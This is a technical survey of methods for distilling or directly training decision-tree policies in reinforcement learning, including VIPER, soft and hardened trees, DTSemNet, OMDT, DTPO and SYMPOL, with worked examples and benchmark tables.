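On a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move right, a three-node tree, with one test and two leaves, lasted the full 200 steps. On HalfCheetah, the tree scored 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189, but it needed 9,757 nodes. INTERPRETER's 64-node trees, which can also test differences between inputs, matched a different teacher on HalfCheetah, so testing only one input at a time may account for much of the larger tree's size.

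### No gain from weighting on standard Pong

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* contradicts the claim that weighting makes trees smaller. On the standard Atari version of *Pong*, DAgger and Q-DAgger trees with the same number of nodes scored about the same on average. On simple control tasks, Q-DAgger did not achieve a lower weighted loss than DAgger, although it is designed to reduce that loss.

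One possible reason the researchers suggest is that the weights are only as good as the Q-function. Their Atari teachers were trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, so the weights had to come from action probabilities. Another possible reason is that their trees can test differences between inputs. If a single test of the ball's height minus the paddle's gives the right action in both ordinary and critical states, the tree has less need to prioritize one kind of state over the other.

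Their remaining suggestion is that the type of size limit matters. They capped the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues capped the depth. With a cap on leaves, the usual software makes the most useful split anywhere in the tree first. With a cap on depth, it splits every mixed group of states until it reaches the limit, even where the choice of action hardly matters. Resampling removes many of these unimportant states from the data, so it could save many nodes under a depth limit but few under a leaf limit.

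A fourth difference is the weight itself. As published, INTERPRETER's formula subtracts the lowest Q-value from the average Q-value, whereas VIPER subtracts it from V. With two actions, this halves every weight, so their relative sizes stay the same. With three actions, Q-values of 10, 0 and 0 give a weight of 3.3, while 10, 10 and 0 give 6.7. The state with only one good action therefore counts for less than the state with two, when it should count for more. VIPER's formula gives both states a weight of 10.

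No experiment has distinguished between these explanations. INTERPRETER still uses the weights when a Q-function is available, because they give a better theoretical guarantee, and switches to plain DAgger when actions are continuous. CART runs quickly, so anyone with a Q-function can fit trees with and without the weights and compare them.

### A separate price for each wrong action

With three or more actions, VIPER's weight has a flaw that better Q-values can't fix. In a state where "left" is worth 10, "stay" 9.9 and "right" 0, VIPER assigns a weight of 10 and penalizes "stay" as heavily as "right". If that state shares a leaf with four states where "stay" is worth 10 and the other actions 9, "left" wins the weighted vote by 10 to 4. Choosing "left" loses a total of 4 across the leaf, while "stay" would lose only 0.1.

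*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using the value lost by taking each action to grow the tree. If a leaf outputs action *a*, its loss is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over its states. Early in the tree, there may be no split that changes the best action on either side, so no split would reduce this loss. The method therefore scores splits by the entropy of the losses, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the actions, which can still tell such splits apart.

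Their method learns only from the teacher's episodes, and so assumes that the student will visit much the same states. That is reasonable for a large tree that copies the teacher closely, but not for a small one. For small trees, they add a fixed penalty α for every disagreement with the teacher, which moves the method back towards behaviour cloning. On cart-pole with a maximum return of 200, the effect depended on size:

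| Maximum nodes | Behaviour cloning | Action prices only | Prices and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 199.2 | 194.7 |

Li and colleagues report that their method achieved the highest return in 15 of 18 settings across three control tasks. That count uses the best of the method's four variants, and they also chose α based on the return it gave. The variant in the last column, taken alone, beat behaviour cloning in 11 settings and tied in one.

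On the *Pong* version from the VIPER experiments, with tree size capped at 80, VIPER restricted to the teacher's episodes scored −7.6, so its weights could not make up for the missing states. With the new splitting rule, the same restricted procedure matched full VIPER closely, with both scoring at or near 21. Its tree also visited states much closer to the teacher's, at a statistical distance of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for VIPER. This matters if the tree is meant to explain the network, because VIPER's data include states that the network might never reach by itself, and the tree uses some of its tests on them.

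### Several trees for one agent, and several agents

Small trees can also do better when each handles only part of the state space. INTERPRETER's two-part *Tennis* player used a division chosen by hand. *MoËT* (2019) learns the division together with the trees, and its boundaries can be slanted. A reader has to understand these boundaries as well as the trees. Saulières reports that the MoËT_h variant beat VIPER on both return and fidelity, but Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, judged the improvement too small to justify the more complicated policy.

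The simplest extension of VIPER to teams of agents, called IVIPER, fits a tree for one agent at a time while networks control all the others. Each tree is therefore trained with expert teammates but then used with other trees, which make different mistakes.

MAVIPER collects data with all the trees playing together and grows them in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded state. If too few of the trees would choose the right action, it drops that state, on the reasoning that one agent's correct move achieves little when its teammates get theirs wrong. It also changes the weight to the return an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over the other agents' possible actions.

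In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets while an adversary tried to work out which was the real one. Using trees four levels deep against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded 33% of the time, and MAVIPER's success rate was 44 percentage points higher. MAVIPER's defenders mostly attended to one target each, while IVIPER's both attended to the real one, which also helped the adversary identify it. For the adversary, which acts alone, plain behaviour cloning did as well as either method. The two methods performed similarly in most cases when a single tree joined a team of networks, so joint training is worth its complexity mainly when trees have to cooperate.

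### Dividing the state space among linear formulas

The methods so far mostly concern discrete actions. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) handle continuous actions without a tree. They place reference points in the state space and give each a linear formula for the action. In any state, the student uses the formula of the nearest point. This rule divides the state space into regions called Voronoi cells.

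The method starts with one point and fits its formula to the teacher's recorded actions. It then looks for states that are far from their reference point and where the teacher's Q-function gives a low value to the student's action. It groups these states into clusters, places new points at the cluster centres, and fits all the formulas again. Over 20 runs, this needed far fewer formulas than placing new points at random:

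| Task | Teacher's return | Guided by Q: return (formulas) | Random: return (formulas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 (6) | 91.9 (14) |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 (56) | 160.8 (152) |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 (117) | 195.1 (364) |

In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A run with only three regions used this formula near the bottom, where *x* is the position and *v* the velocity:

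$$\text{force} = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

At x = −0.573, a stationary car gets a force of −0.51, so it backs up the left slope. If it returns at a velocity of 0.03, a force of +0.69 speeds it up to the right. A reader can work out the whole strategy from three such formulas, but would struggle to do so from the walker's 117 formulas, which each have 24 inputs.

Deproost and colleagues want to know how much worse the student's action is than the teacher's, but their selection rule ranks states by the value of the student's action alone. A state where student and teacher would both earn 2 therefore gets a new region before one where the student would earn 5 and the teacher 10. Ranking by V(s) − Q(s, a), the return lost by taking the student's action, would avoid this. The training data also come only from the teacher's episodes, which may contribute to the large loss on the walker, since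 a walking robot that stumbles soon reaches unfamiliar states.

ORCAID, a method by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, fits a tree with slanted tests and a linear formula in each leaf. In each round of its DAgger loop, it collects the states the student visits and keeps those where student and teacher differ significantly. It also groups the recorded states into clusters, so that the most common situations don't dominate the fit, and adds random noise to the cluster centres before querying the teacher for its actions there. The noise provides training examples just outside the teacher's usual path.

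ORCAID was compared with several methods, including an axis-aligned tree trained with DAgger, which is roughly VIPER without the weights. ORCAID got at least as much reward as this tree on all nine tasks. In MountainCar, it merged its leaves into two rules that performed as well as the network. Training on HalfCheetah took about 30 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for the axis-aligned tree. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues observed that a student with a smaller average error does not always get more reward, because small errors can build up and take it off course.

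### Pruning with the return as the test

Weights try to predict which parts of a tree matter, while the pruning method of Ringer and Tokic measures it by running the policy again after each cut. The method accepts a cut only if the return is at least

$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{previous}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big)$$

Here Δ is the largest drop in return allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest return allowed at any step, and Γ is the original tree's return minus Δ. Suppose a cart-pole tree earns 500, Δ is 25 and Φ is 400. After the first cut, the tree must still earn at least 475. If it earns 480, the next tree must earn at least 455, and the requirement can keep falling until it reaches 400. Γ caps the requirement, which would otherwise rise when pruning happened to raise the return, and block later cuts.

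Running the policy after every cut is slow, so the algorithm removes branches in batches. If a batch fails the test, the algorithm splits it in half and tries each half separately, until it has found the branches that must stay. In most tasks, this method did better than either limiting the tree's depth or leaving nearly uniform groups unsplit, two standard methods that never check the return.

Pruning needs no Q-function, so it can follow any fitting method above that produces a tree. Its weakness is that returns are noisy, so a procedure that makes hundreds of accept-or-reject decisions will accept some cuts by luck. The final tree therefore needs testing on fresh episodes, as does a VIPER tree selected as the best of 80.

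## Training soft decision trees and turning them into ordinary ones

CART chooses a tree's tests one by one. Gradient descent could adjust them all at once, but it can't train yes-or-no tests. A *soft decision tree* solves this by taking each branch with a probability that changes smoothly with the tree's weights. Researchers then usually convert the trained tree into an ordinary one. This conversion, called *hardening*, can turn a policy with a perfect score into one that fails within a few steps.

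### Replacing yes-or-no tests with probabilities

Most later work follows the design of Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. At inner node *i*, the probability of going right is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the state, w_i contains one weight for each input, b_i shifts the boundary, and β sets how steeply the probability rises from 0 to 1. The probability of reaching a leaf ℓ, written P^ℓ(x), is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. For a leaf reached by going right at the root and then left, it is p_1(1 − p_2). Each leaf has a fixed distribution Q^ℓ over the actions, and the tree's output is the average of these distributions, weighted by P^ℓ(x).

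The distillation loss compares every leaf with the teacher's action probabilities T:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_{k} T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k$$

(This follows Frosst and Hinton's description in words. Their printed formula takes an additional logarithm, of a negative number.) The loss is low when the leaves that *x* is likely to reach have distributions close to the teacher's. T contains more information than the action labels that CART uses. If the teacher gives the same action a probability of 51% in one state and 99% in another, both states get the same label but different values of T.

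Training can stall when a node sends nearly every example the same way, because the sigmoid is then almost flat. Frosst and Hinton therefore add a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. They halve the penalty at each level down, since uneven splits may be appropriate deeper in the tree.

### From handwritten digits to control tasks

Frosst and Hinton tested their trees on classification. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a soft tree eight levels deep reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when the targets also included a network's predictions. The network reached 99.21%.

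Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) brought the method to reinforcement learning. They distilled a network that plays a version of *Super Mario* into a soft tree and inspected the weights to see which inputs led to which actions. They described the results as preliminary steps.

Silva and colleagues trained soft trees directly on reward, without a teacher. On LunarLander, their best soft tree averaged 97.9, compared with 87.7 for their best network.

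*CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) went back to imitation, with hand-written controllers as teachers. Its cascading tree consists of two soft trees in sequence. The first computes a few weighted sums of the inputs, and the second uses those sums to choose the action. On LunarLander, a cascading tree with 216 parameters agreed with the teacher in 90.4% of states, compared with 88.9% for an ordinary soft tree with 1,655 parameters.

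Ding and colleagues also found that repeated training on the same data produced quite different trees. By their measure of distance between weights, two soft trees for LunarLander were 0.50 apart on average. The soft trees' distance to the teacher's actual rules was 0.84, hardly less than their distance of 0.92 to a random tree. Trees with different weights can still act alike, but these results suggest that a soft tree's weights should not be read as the teacher's reasons.

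### Why a soft tree is hardly easier to read than a small network

Each node of a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through a sigmoid, as a hidden unit in a simple neural network can. A soft tree for cart-pole with three levels of tests has seven nodes, eight leaves and 51 parameters. A network with one layer of seven hidden units also has 51 parameters, and the counts match at every depth if the network has as many hidden units as the tree has nodes. Because every leaf contributes to the output, a full explanation of any one action involves all seven nodes.

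Frosst and Hinton reduce the problem by using only the most probable leaf, which leaves one path to explain. When the inputs are images, they can also display each node's weights as a picture. One node that separates 3s from 8s responds to the two areas where added strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Other inputs are harder to display. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021), a follow-up to the Mario study, extracts a list of rules instead. Its agent receives a 10-by-10 grid of object codes, so a soft tree for this agent would have 100 weights at every node.

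Soft trees can also be large. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the smallest soft tree with a perfect cart-pole score had 52 parameters, while an ordinary tree needed only 6. In MountainCar, soft trees more than seven levels deep had more parameters than the teacher. Soft trees also failed to drive a simulated racing car from images, although ordinary trees at least 16 levels deep matched the teacher on each individual track.

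### What hardening changes

Silva and colleagues harden a soft tree by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node, replacing the node's probability with a yes-or-no test on that feature, and reducing each leaf to its most probable action.

The last two changes can alter the policy even if every node already uses a single feature. Suppose a node goes right with probability 0.55. The left leaf gives action A a probability of 0.9, and the right leaf gives it 0.4. The soft tree's probability for A is

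$$0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4 = 0.625$$

so A is its most probable action. The hardened tree always goes right in this state, where B has a probability of 0.6, so it picks B. With these leaves, the two trees disagree whenever the probability of going right is between 0.5 and 0.8.

A steeper sigmoid makes such disagreements rarer. Multiplying β by ten raises the 0.55 to 0.88, which lowers the probability of A to 0.46, so both trees pick B. But a very steep sigmoid is flat almost everywhere, which brings back the original problem for gradient descent. One remedy is to anneal β, starting with a small value and raising it during training. Annealing doesn't help with the first change, because a steep test can still depend on every input.

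Dropping weights can do more harm. Ding and colleagues quote a cart-pole rule that pushes right if 3 × angle + angular velocity is above zero. Hardening keeps only the angle, which has the larger weight, so the rule becomes "push right if the pole leans right". If the pole leans slightly left but is swinging quickly to the right, the original rule pushes right, which slows the swing, while the hardened rule pushes left, which speeds it up.

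The choice of feature even depends on the units. If the angle were in degrees instead of radians, its weight in the same rule would be about 0.05, and hardening would keep the angular velocity instead. The printed formulas of Silva and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues also select the largest weight rather than the weight with the largest absolute value, so if applied literally, they would select a small positive weight over a strongly negative one.

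### How much return hardening costs

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, measured the cost for continuous actions. The table combines some of their results with those of the two earlier studies:

| Study | Task and tree | Soft | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 |
| Silva and colleagues | LunarLander | 97.9 | −88.0 |
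| Ding and colleagues | Cart-pole, soft tree | 500 | 42.5 |
| Ding and colleagues | Cart-pole, cascading tree | 500 | 497.8 |
| Ding and colleagues | LunarLander, soft tree | 191.3 | −93.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | LunarLander, cascading tree | 199.5 | 7.1 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Figure-8 traffic | 1,033.2 | 322.9 |

The pendulum tree had only two leaves. In its soft form, it could blend two fixed forces in any proportion and so respond smoothly to all four inputs. After hardening, it could only apply one test to one input and choose one of the two forces, which is far too crude to balance a pole.

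On cart-pole, Ding and colleagues' hardened soft trees scored about 40 at every depth, as one would expect if they no longer used the angular velocity. The cascading tree kept nearly all of its score, probably because hardening doesn't change the weighted sums that its first tree computes. Frosst and Hinton's results also suggest that dropping weights does more harm than switching to yes-or-no branching, since using only the most probable leaf barely reduced accuracy on their classification tasks.

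The LunarLander results fit this explanation less well. Ding and colleagues hardened each half of the cascading tree separately. In three of four configurations, hardening the second half did more damage, even though each test in that half loses only one of its two weights.

### Training on hard tests from the start

Paleja and colleagues avoid the final conversion by hardening the tree at every step of training. Each node picks its largest weight in absolute value, applies a yes-or-no test to that feature, and sends the state down one branch. To train these choices anyway, they use the *straight-through* trick, which *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), an extended version of their paper, writes as

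$$h = h_{\text{hard}} + h_{\text{soft}} - \text{stop}(h_{\text{soft}})$$

The last two terms cancel, so the value of *h* is the hard choice. But "stop" makes the software treat the last term as a constant, so the gradient is that of the soft choice. For example, suppose a node has weights 2 and 1 and subtracts a bias of 1. With the hard choice, it tests whether 2 times the first input exceeds 1, which means the input must exceed 0.5. In the soft choice, the two features have shares of 0.73 and 0.27, so training can still raise the second weight until the node tests the second feature instead.

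On Figure-8, where a car has to keep traffic flowing through a crossing, this raised the return from 322.9 for the hardened tree to 1,003.8, and both trees had 16 leaves. On the pendulum, it raised the return from 5 to 984, but the new tree had 32 leaves instead of two, so some of that gain may come from its size.

Paleja and colleagues also put linear formulas in the leaves and limit how many features each formula can use. On the continuous version of LunarLander, where a score of 200 counts as a successful landing, trees with eight leaves averaged 190 with one feature per formula, 258 with two and 301 with all eight. The best network averaged 299. For example, when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero, the one-feature tree sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5. SYMPOL,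 from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), also trains hard trees directly.

### A heat-pump controller grown one test at a time

Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, distilled a deep Q-network that controls the heat pump in a simulated house. Its inputs are the hour, the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the lowest comfortable indoor temperature, and it chooses among five settings. The reward penalizes discomfort and electricity costs.

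Most soft trees are full, with the same number of tests on every path, so each new level doubles the number of leaves. Training can also be unstable, because a small change near the root sends different states to the nodes below. Van Puyvelde and colleagues instead grow the tree from the top:

```
train the root on all recorded states
divide the states between its two leaves
repeat until the tree has N tests:
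    measure how far each leaf is from the teacher
    turn the worst leaf into a test with two new leaves
    train this test only on the states that reach it
```

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are equal. A full tree with seven tests has three on every path. An asymmetric tree can handle an easy situation with one test and use the others where the teacher's behaviour is more complicated.

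The researchers compared the two kinds of tree with at most 3, 7, 15 or 31 tests. They trained the trees on two months of data and evaluated them on 14 other days. With enough tests, the asymmetric trees came closer to the teacher's average daily reward than full trees of the same size. The researchers reported only box plots of reward. They didn't report how often the trees and the teacher chose the same action, or compare the trees before and after hardening, so the results don't show how much of the remaining gap hardening causes.

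The order of the steps may add to that gap. As the paper describes it, each test learns from states that the soft tests above it have sorted using several inputs. Hardening comes after training and reduces each test to one input, so some states reach nodes that weren't trained on them. Hardening each test before training the next would let the lower tests adapt, though the method would be greedy, like CART. Adding the indoor temperature minus the comfort limit as an input would also help, since discomfort depends on this difference and a hardened test can't compute it.

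### Oblique trees without approximation

If dropping weights causes much of the damage, one alternative is to keep them and make only the branching hard, which gives an oblique tree. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) train such trees by ordinary gradient descent in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*. They object that the straight-through trick computes the output with one function and the gradient with another, and that the resulting errors can build up over the many steps of reinforcement learning.

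DTSemNet, a method by Panda and colleagues, represents the tree as a neural network made only of linear operations and ReLUs, units that output max(0, z) for an input z. Each weight in the tree corresponds to one trainable weight in the network, and the other weights are fixed. Panda and colleagues prove that the network's highest-scoring class is always the tree's output.

A simple scoring rule shows how this is possible. Each leaf gets a penalty for every test on its path that the state fails, equal to the amount by which the state fails that test. For example, a state with a weighted sum of 0.2 at the root belongs on the positive side, so every leaf on the negative side gets a penalty of at least 0.2. Except in ties, only the leaf that the tree would reach has a total penalty of zero. A ReLU can compute each penalty, and the penalties change gradually with the weights, so gradient descent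 can train the weights.

Continuous actions are harder, because training has to fit a formula in each leaf as well as the tests. With the straight-through trick, each state updates only the formula in the leaf it reaches. If a test later sends that state to another leaf, the formula there hasn't been trained on it and gives a poor action, so training tends to move the state back, and many leaves end up barely used. Panda and colleagues start by combining the outputs of the best *k* leaves, with *k* at least 2, and train the formulas in all of those leaves. They then lower *k* step by step to 1, which leaves an ordinary tree. At each value of *k*, the output and the gradient come from the same function.

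On tasks with up to ten discrete actions and 32 inputs, DTSemNet matched neural networks and clearly outperformed other trees, whether trained by gradient descent or by imitation. It also outperformed them on tasks with continuous actions, but the differences between methods were smaller.

DTSemNet learned these policies from reward, but it is also a classifier, so it could replace CART in a DAgger loop. Its trees can be hard to read. With 32 inputs, each test has 32 weights and a threshold, so the 15 tests of a 16-leaf tree contain 495 numbers. Deleting the smallest weights would shorten the tests, but this is a milder form of hardening, so the return would have to be measured again.

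## Deciding whether to distil or to train a tree directly

DTSemNet's trees learned from reward, without a teacher. Training a tree this way is always possible and sometimes better than distilling, because the small tree that best copies a strong teacher is not necessarily the small tree with the highest return.

### A good copy that never reaches the goal

A robot has to cross this grid from the bottom left to the top right. It can only move right or up, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Each move takes one step, but entering a muddy square takes two.

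```
y=2    mud      mud      goal
y=1    mud      clear    clear
y=0    start    clear    pit
       x=0      x=1      x=2
```

The teacher goes right, up, right, up and reaches the goal in four steps. A tree with two leaves has only one test, so it can't reproduce this path. The closest copy is "right if x < 2, otherwise up". It agrees with the teacher in six of the seven squares where the robot has to choose, but it drives into the pit on its second move. The tree "up if y < 2, otherwise right" agrees in only four squares, but it crosses the mud and reaches the goal in seven steps. No other two-leaf tree reaches the goal.

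Collecting more states, as DAgger does, would not help, since the count of six already includes every square. VIPER's weights don't help either. If falling into the pit counts as 100 lost steps, an agent following either of the two trees with the lowest weighted error avoids the pit but ends up pushing against a wall forever. VIPER computes the weights as if the teacher takes over after each mistake, so a bump into a wall counts as one lost step.

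*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example, a maze in which each move has a 10% chance of slipping into an unintended neighbouring cell. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, meaning up to four tests in a row. A depth-2 tree with a different policy takes 13.3 steps. Equally good policies can also differ in complexity. In some of the paper's tasks, a depth-2 tree was optimal, but the optimal policy that a standard solver happened to return did not fit into a tree of depth 5. Distilling that policy would have required a large tree without achieving a higher return.

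### Optimal trees for small, known environments

If the environment is available as a Markov decision process, a complete list of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, a solver can search for the best tree of a given size. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a method of this kind called OMDT. It maximizes

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,R(s,a)$$

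subject to

$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}, \qquad x_{s,a} \le \frac{\pi_{s,a}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here x_{s,a} is the discounted number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and p_0(s) is the probability of starting in *s*. The equation requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. π_{s,a} is 1 if the tree chooses *a* in *s* and 0 otherwise, so the inequality rules out every action the tree does not choose. Further constraints give each node one feature and one threshold, give each leaf one action, and trace every state to its leaf.

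Without the tree, this would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The yes-or-no variables make it a mixed-integer program, whose solving time can grow exponentially with its size. The solver keeps track of the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. When the best tree's reward reaches that limit, the solver has proved that no better tree of that size exists.

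Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER at depth 3, or at most eight leaves, on 13 tasks. VIPER's teacher was an exactly optimal policy, so a weak teacher can't explain its losses. In these results, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 that of the optimal policy of any size:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
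| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT's 11 reported wins include three ties at 1.00. In the frozen lake, an agent slides around a grid and has to avoid holes. On the largest map, VIPER's tree used some of its leaves for the right-hand side of the grid, which the teacher often visits but the tree never reaches. It had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the other side.

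Some of OMDT's advantage comes from its exact solver rather than from ignoring the teacher. The XOR task rewards an "exactly one of two" rule, which greedy splitting fails to find. A depth-3 tree can earn the full return there, so VIPER scores low because of CART's greedy splitting rather than the representation gap. To separate the two causes, an experiment would also have to use an exact solver to fit the best possible imitation tree.

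Within two hours, OMDT proved its tree optimal on only seven of the 13 tasks, and tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, was too large for it to match VIPER. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) split the problem into rounds in *SPOT*. Each round evaluates the current tree, then finds the best new tree with the resulting values held fixed. They report that this is about ten times as fast as earlier methods, but a tree that is optimal for fixed values isn't necessarily the best tree overall.

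dtPaynt, the tool of Andriushchenko and colleagues, searches whole families of trees at a time. For each family, it lists the actions that at least one member could take in each state, and computes the best policy using those actions. If even this policy earns no more than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the family. Otherwise it checks whether a single tree can express the policy, and if none can, it splits the family in two.

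With 20 minutes per run, dtPaynt and OMDT did about equally well on tasks with fewer than 3,000 state-action pairs. On the larger tasks, which had up to 10,000 states, OMDT did not beat dtPaynt at any depth. Both tools usually ran out of time before finishing the search, so most of these trees are not proven optimal. dtPaynt can also shrink an existing tree. In a task with 1.5 million states, a tree that copied an optimal policy had 236 tests, and dtPaynt cut it to 22 while losing less than 1% of the performance.

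These methods all need the full model. For deterministic environments, *In Search of Trees* (2024) needs only a simulator. Its algorithm runs candidate trees and uses the recorded paths to rule out others without running them. Given a fixed list of thresholds and starting states, it finds a tree that reaches the goal in the fewest steps.

### Policy gradients with regression trees

For most problems there is only a simulator, often a random one. DTPO, the method for which Vos and Verwer trained the four-leaf cart-pole tree described earlier, adapts policy-gradient training to trees. It starts from a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and then repeats these steps:

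```
run the current tree for 10,000 steps
estimate how much better or worse than usual each action turned out
raise the probabilities of the better actions, lower the others
fit a new regression tree to the adjusted probabilities
keep the new tree if it improves the training objective
```

DTPO fits a regression tree, which is a CART tree whose leaves output numbers, here one probability per action. If pushing right worked well in some state, the target probability for that action might rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and DTPO fits the new tree to the new target. It uses the gradient only to set the targets, so the tree doesn't have to be differentiable. Every ten rounds, DTPO tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action, and at the end it returns the best version tested.

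With at most 16 leaves, VIPER had the higher average return in ten of 17 environments and DTPO in seven. Much of the difference depended on VIPER's teacher, a deep Q-network. In a three-dimensional navigation task, both the teacher and VIPER scored 0.00, while DTPO scored 49.3. A network trained with PPO scored 53.2 there, so a better teacher might have closed most of that gap. Tic-tac-toe is stronger evidence for training directly, because the teacher scored 0.98 but VIPER's tree scored only 0.67, compared with 0.86 for DTPO's.

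The ranking was reversed on the 12 × 12 frozen lake, where VIPER's tree scored 0.62, close to its teacher's 0.64, and DTPO's scored 0.15. Eight leaves had been far too few to copy a good policy on this map, but 16 were nearly enough. DTPO could search for any policy but got stuck with a poor one, a common problem for policy-gradient methods. With 128 leaves, the two methods performed about equally well overall.

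DTPO fits each tree from scratch, so each batch must contain enough experience to relearn the whole policy. Vos and Verwer recommend 50,000 steps per batch for harder tasks. A full run of 1,500 batches took about 15 million steps and usually at most two hours, compared with up to eight hours for training the Q-network and running VIPER.

### Gradient training of axis-aligned trees

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* presents SYMPOL, which trains a single tree by gradient descent. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. As in the method of Paleja and colleagues, the node applies a yes-or-no test to its highest-scoring feature, and the straight-through trick supplies the gradient. Because the tree already uses hard tests during training, it doesn't need to be hardened afterwards.

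To keep training stable, SYMPOL gradually increases the experience it collects between updates to 128 times the initial amount. A neural network estimates the value function during training but is not part of the final policy.

The comparison below uses trees distilled with a simplified version of VIPER without weights. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which presents SYMPOL again, notes that this version does about as well as VIPER when trees are small. SYMPOL's trees averaged 51 nodes after pruning, and the distilled trees averaged 60.

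| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −72 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 97 | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −323 | −1,251 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | 241 |

SYMPOL's lead on the last two tasks probably overstates the case against distillation. Ringer and Tokic's pruned 32-leaf tree averaged 206 on the continuous version of LunarLander, with the same number of leaves as the distilled tree in the table was allowed. VIPER's 16-leaf tree in the DTPO experiments earned −207 on a version of the pendulum that allows only full torque to the left or right. The pendulum score of −1,251 may therefore be due largely to copying a smoothly varying torque with fixed outputs.

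SYMPOL itself did poorly on LunarLander, where its score of −57 is far from a successful landing. It did better in grid worlds, where testing one feature at a time suits the task. In a grid world that requires finding a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.95, the network 0.76 and the distilled tree 0.46. Training for a million steps takes under 30 seconds on average, so trying SYMPOL takes little time when a simulator is available.

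### Making each test an action

Another approach changes the task and leaves the learning algorithm mostly alone. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) hide the state from the agent and let it test features against thresholds. Suppose every cart-pole feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The agent starts with only those bounds for each feature. For a small penalty, it can test whether the angle is above 0.5. If it is, the angle's bounds narrow to 0.5 and 1. The agent can then run another test or push the cart. Pushing the cart resets all the bounds to 0 and 1.

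Since the agent's choice depends only on the answers so far, its policy is a decision tree. Each question is a test, each push is a leaf, and the penalty discourages long paths. Any network can learn this policy, and a short procedure extracts the tree by following both answers to every question. During training, a second network receives the full state and helps estimate returns.

Topin and colleagues tested this on a road with three lanes. Driving in the first lane gives 10% less reward, but each pothole in the other lanes subtracts 5. A tree can stay in the first lane without any tests and earn about 45 over 50 units of driving. With a tight depth limit, their method produced a tree that did this, whereas VIPER's tree imitated an expert that dodged the potholes, but hit them. In a manufacturing task, both methods reached or nearly reached the optimal return, but VIPER's trees were about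 six levels deep, compared with about four for Topin and colleagues' method.

The method's weak point is training. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tested it on classification problems with 16 data points and two features, each solvable by a tree of depth 2. None of the deep-learning versions consistently found the best tree. A version that stored exact values in tables did, so they attribute the failures to errors introduced by neural networks.

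They also describe a typical way that training fails. Each question carries an immediate penalty and helps only if good questions and actions follow, which a new agent hasn't learned yet. The agent therefore learns to stop asking, which produces a tree with no tests. Something similar may have happened on the pothole road, where one version of the method produced trees with an average depth of 1.04 and a return of 45.4.

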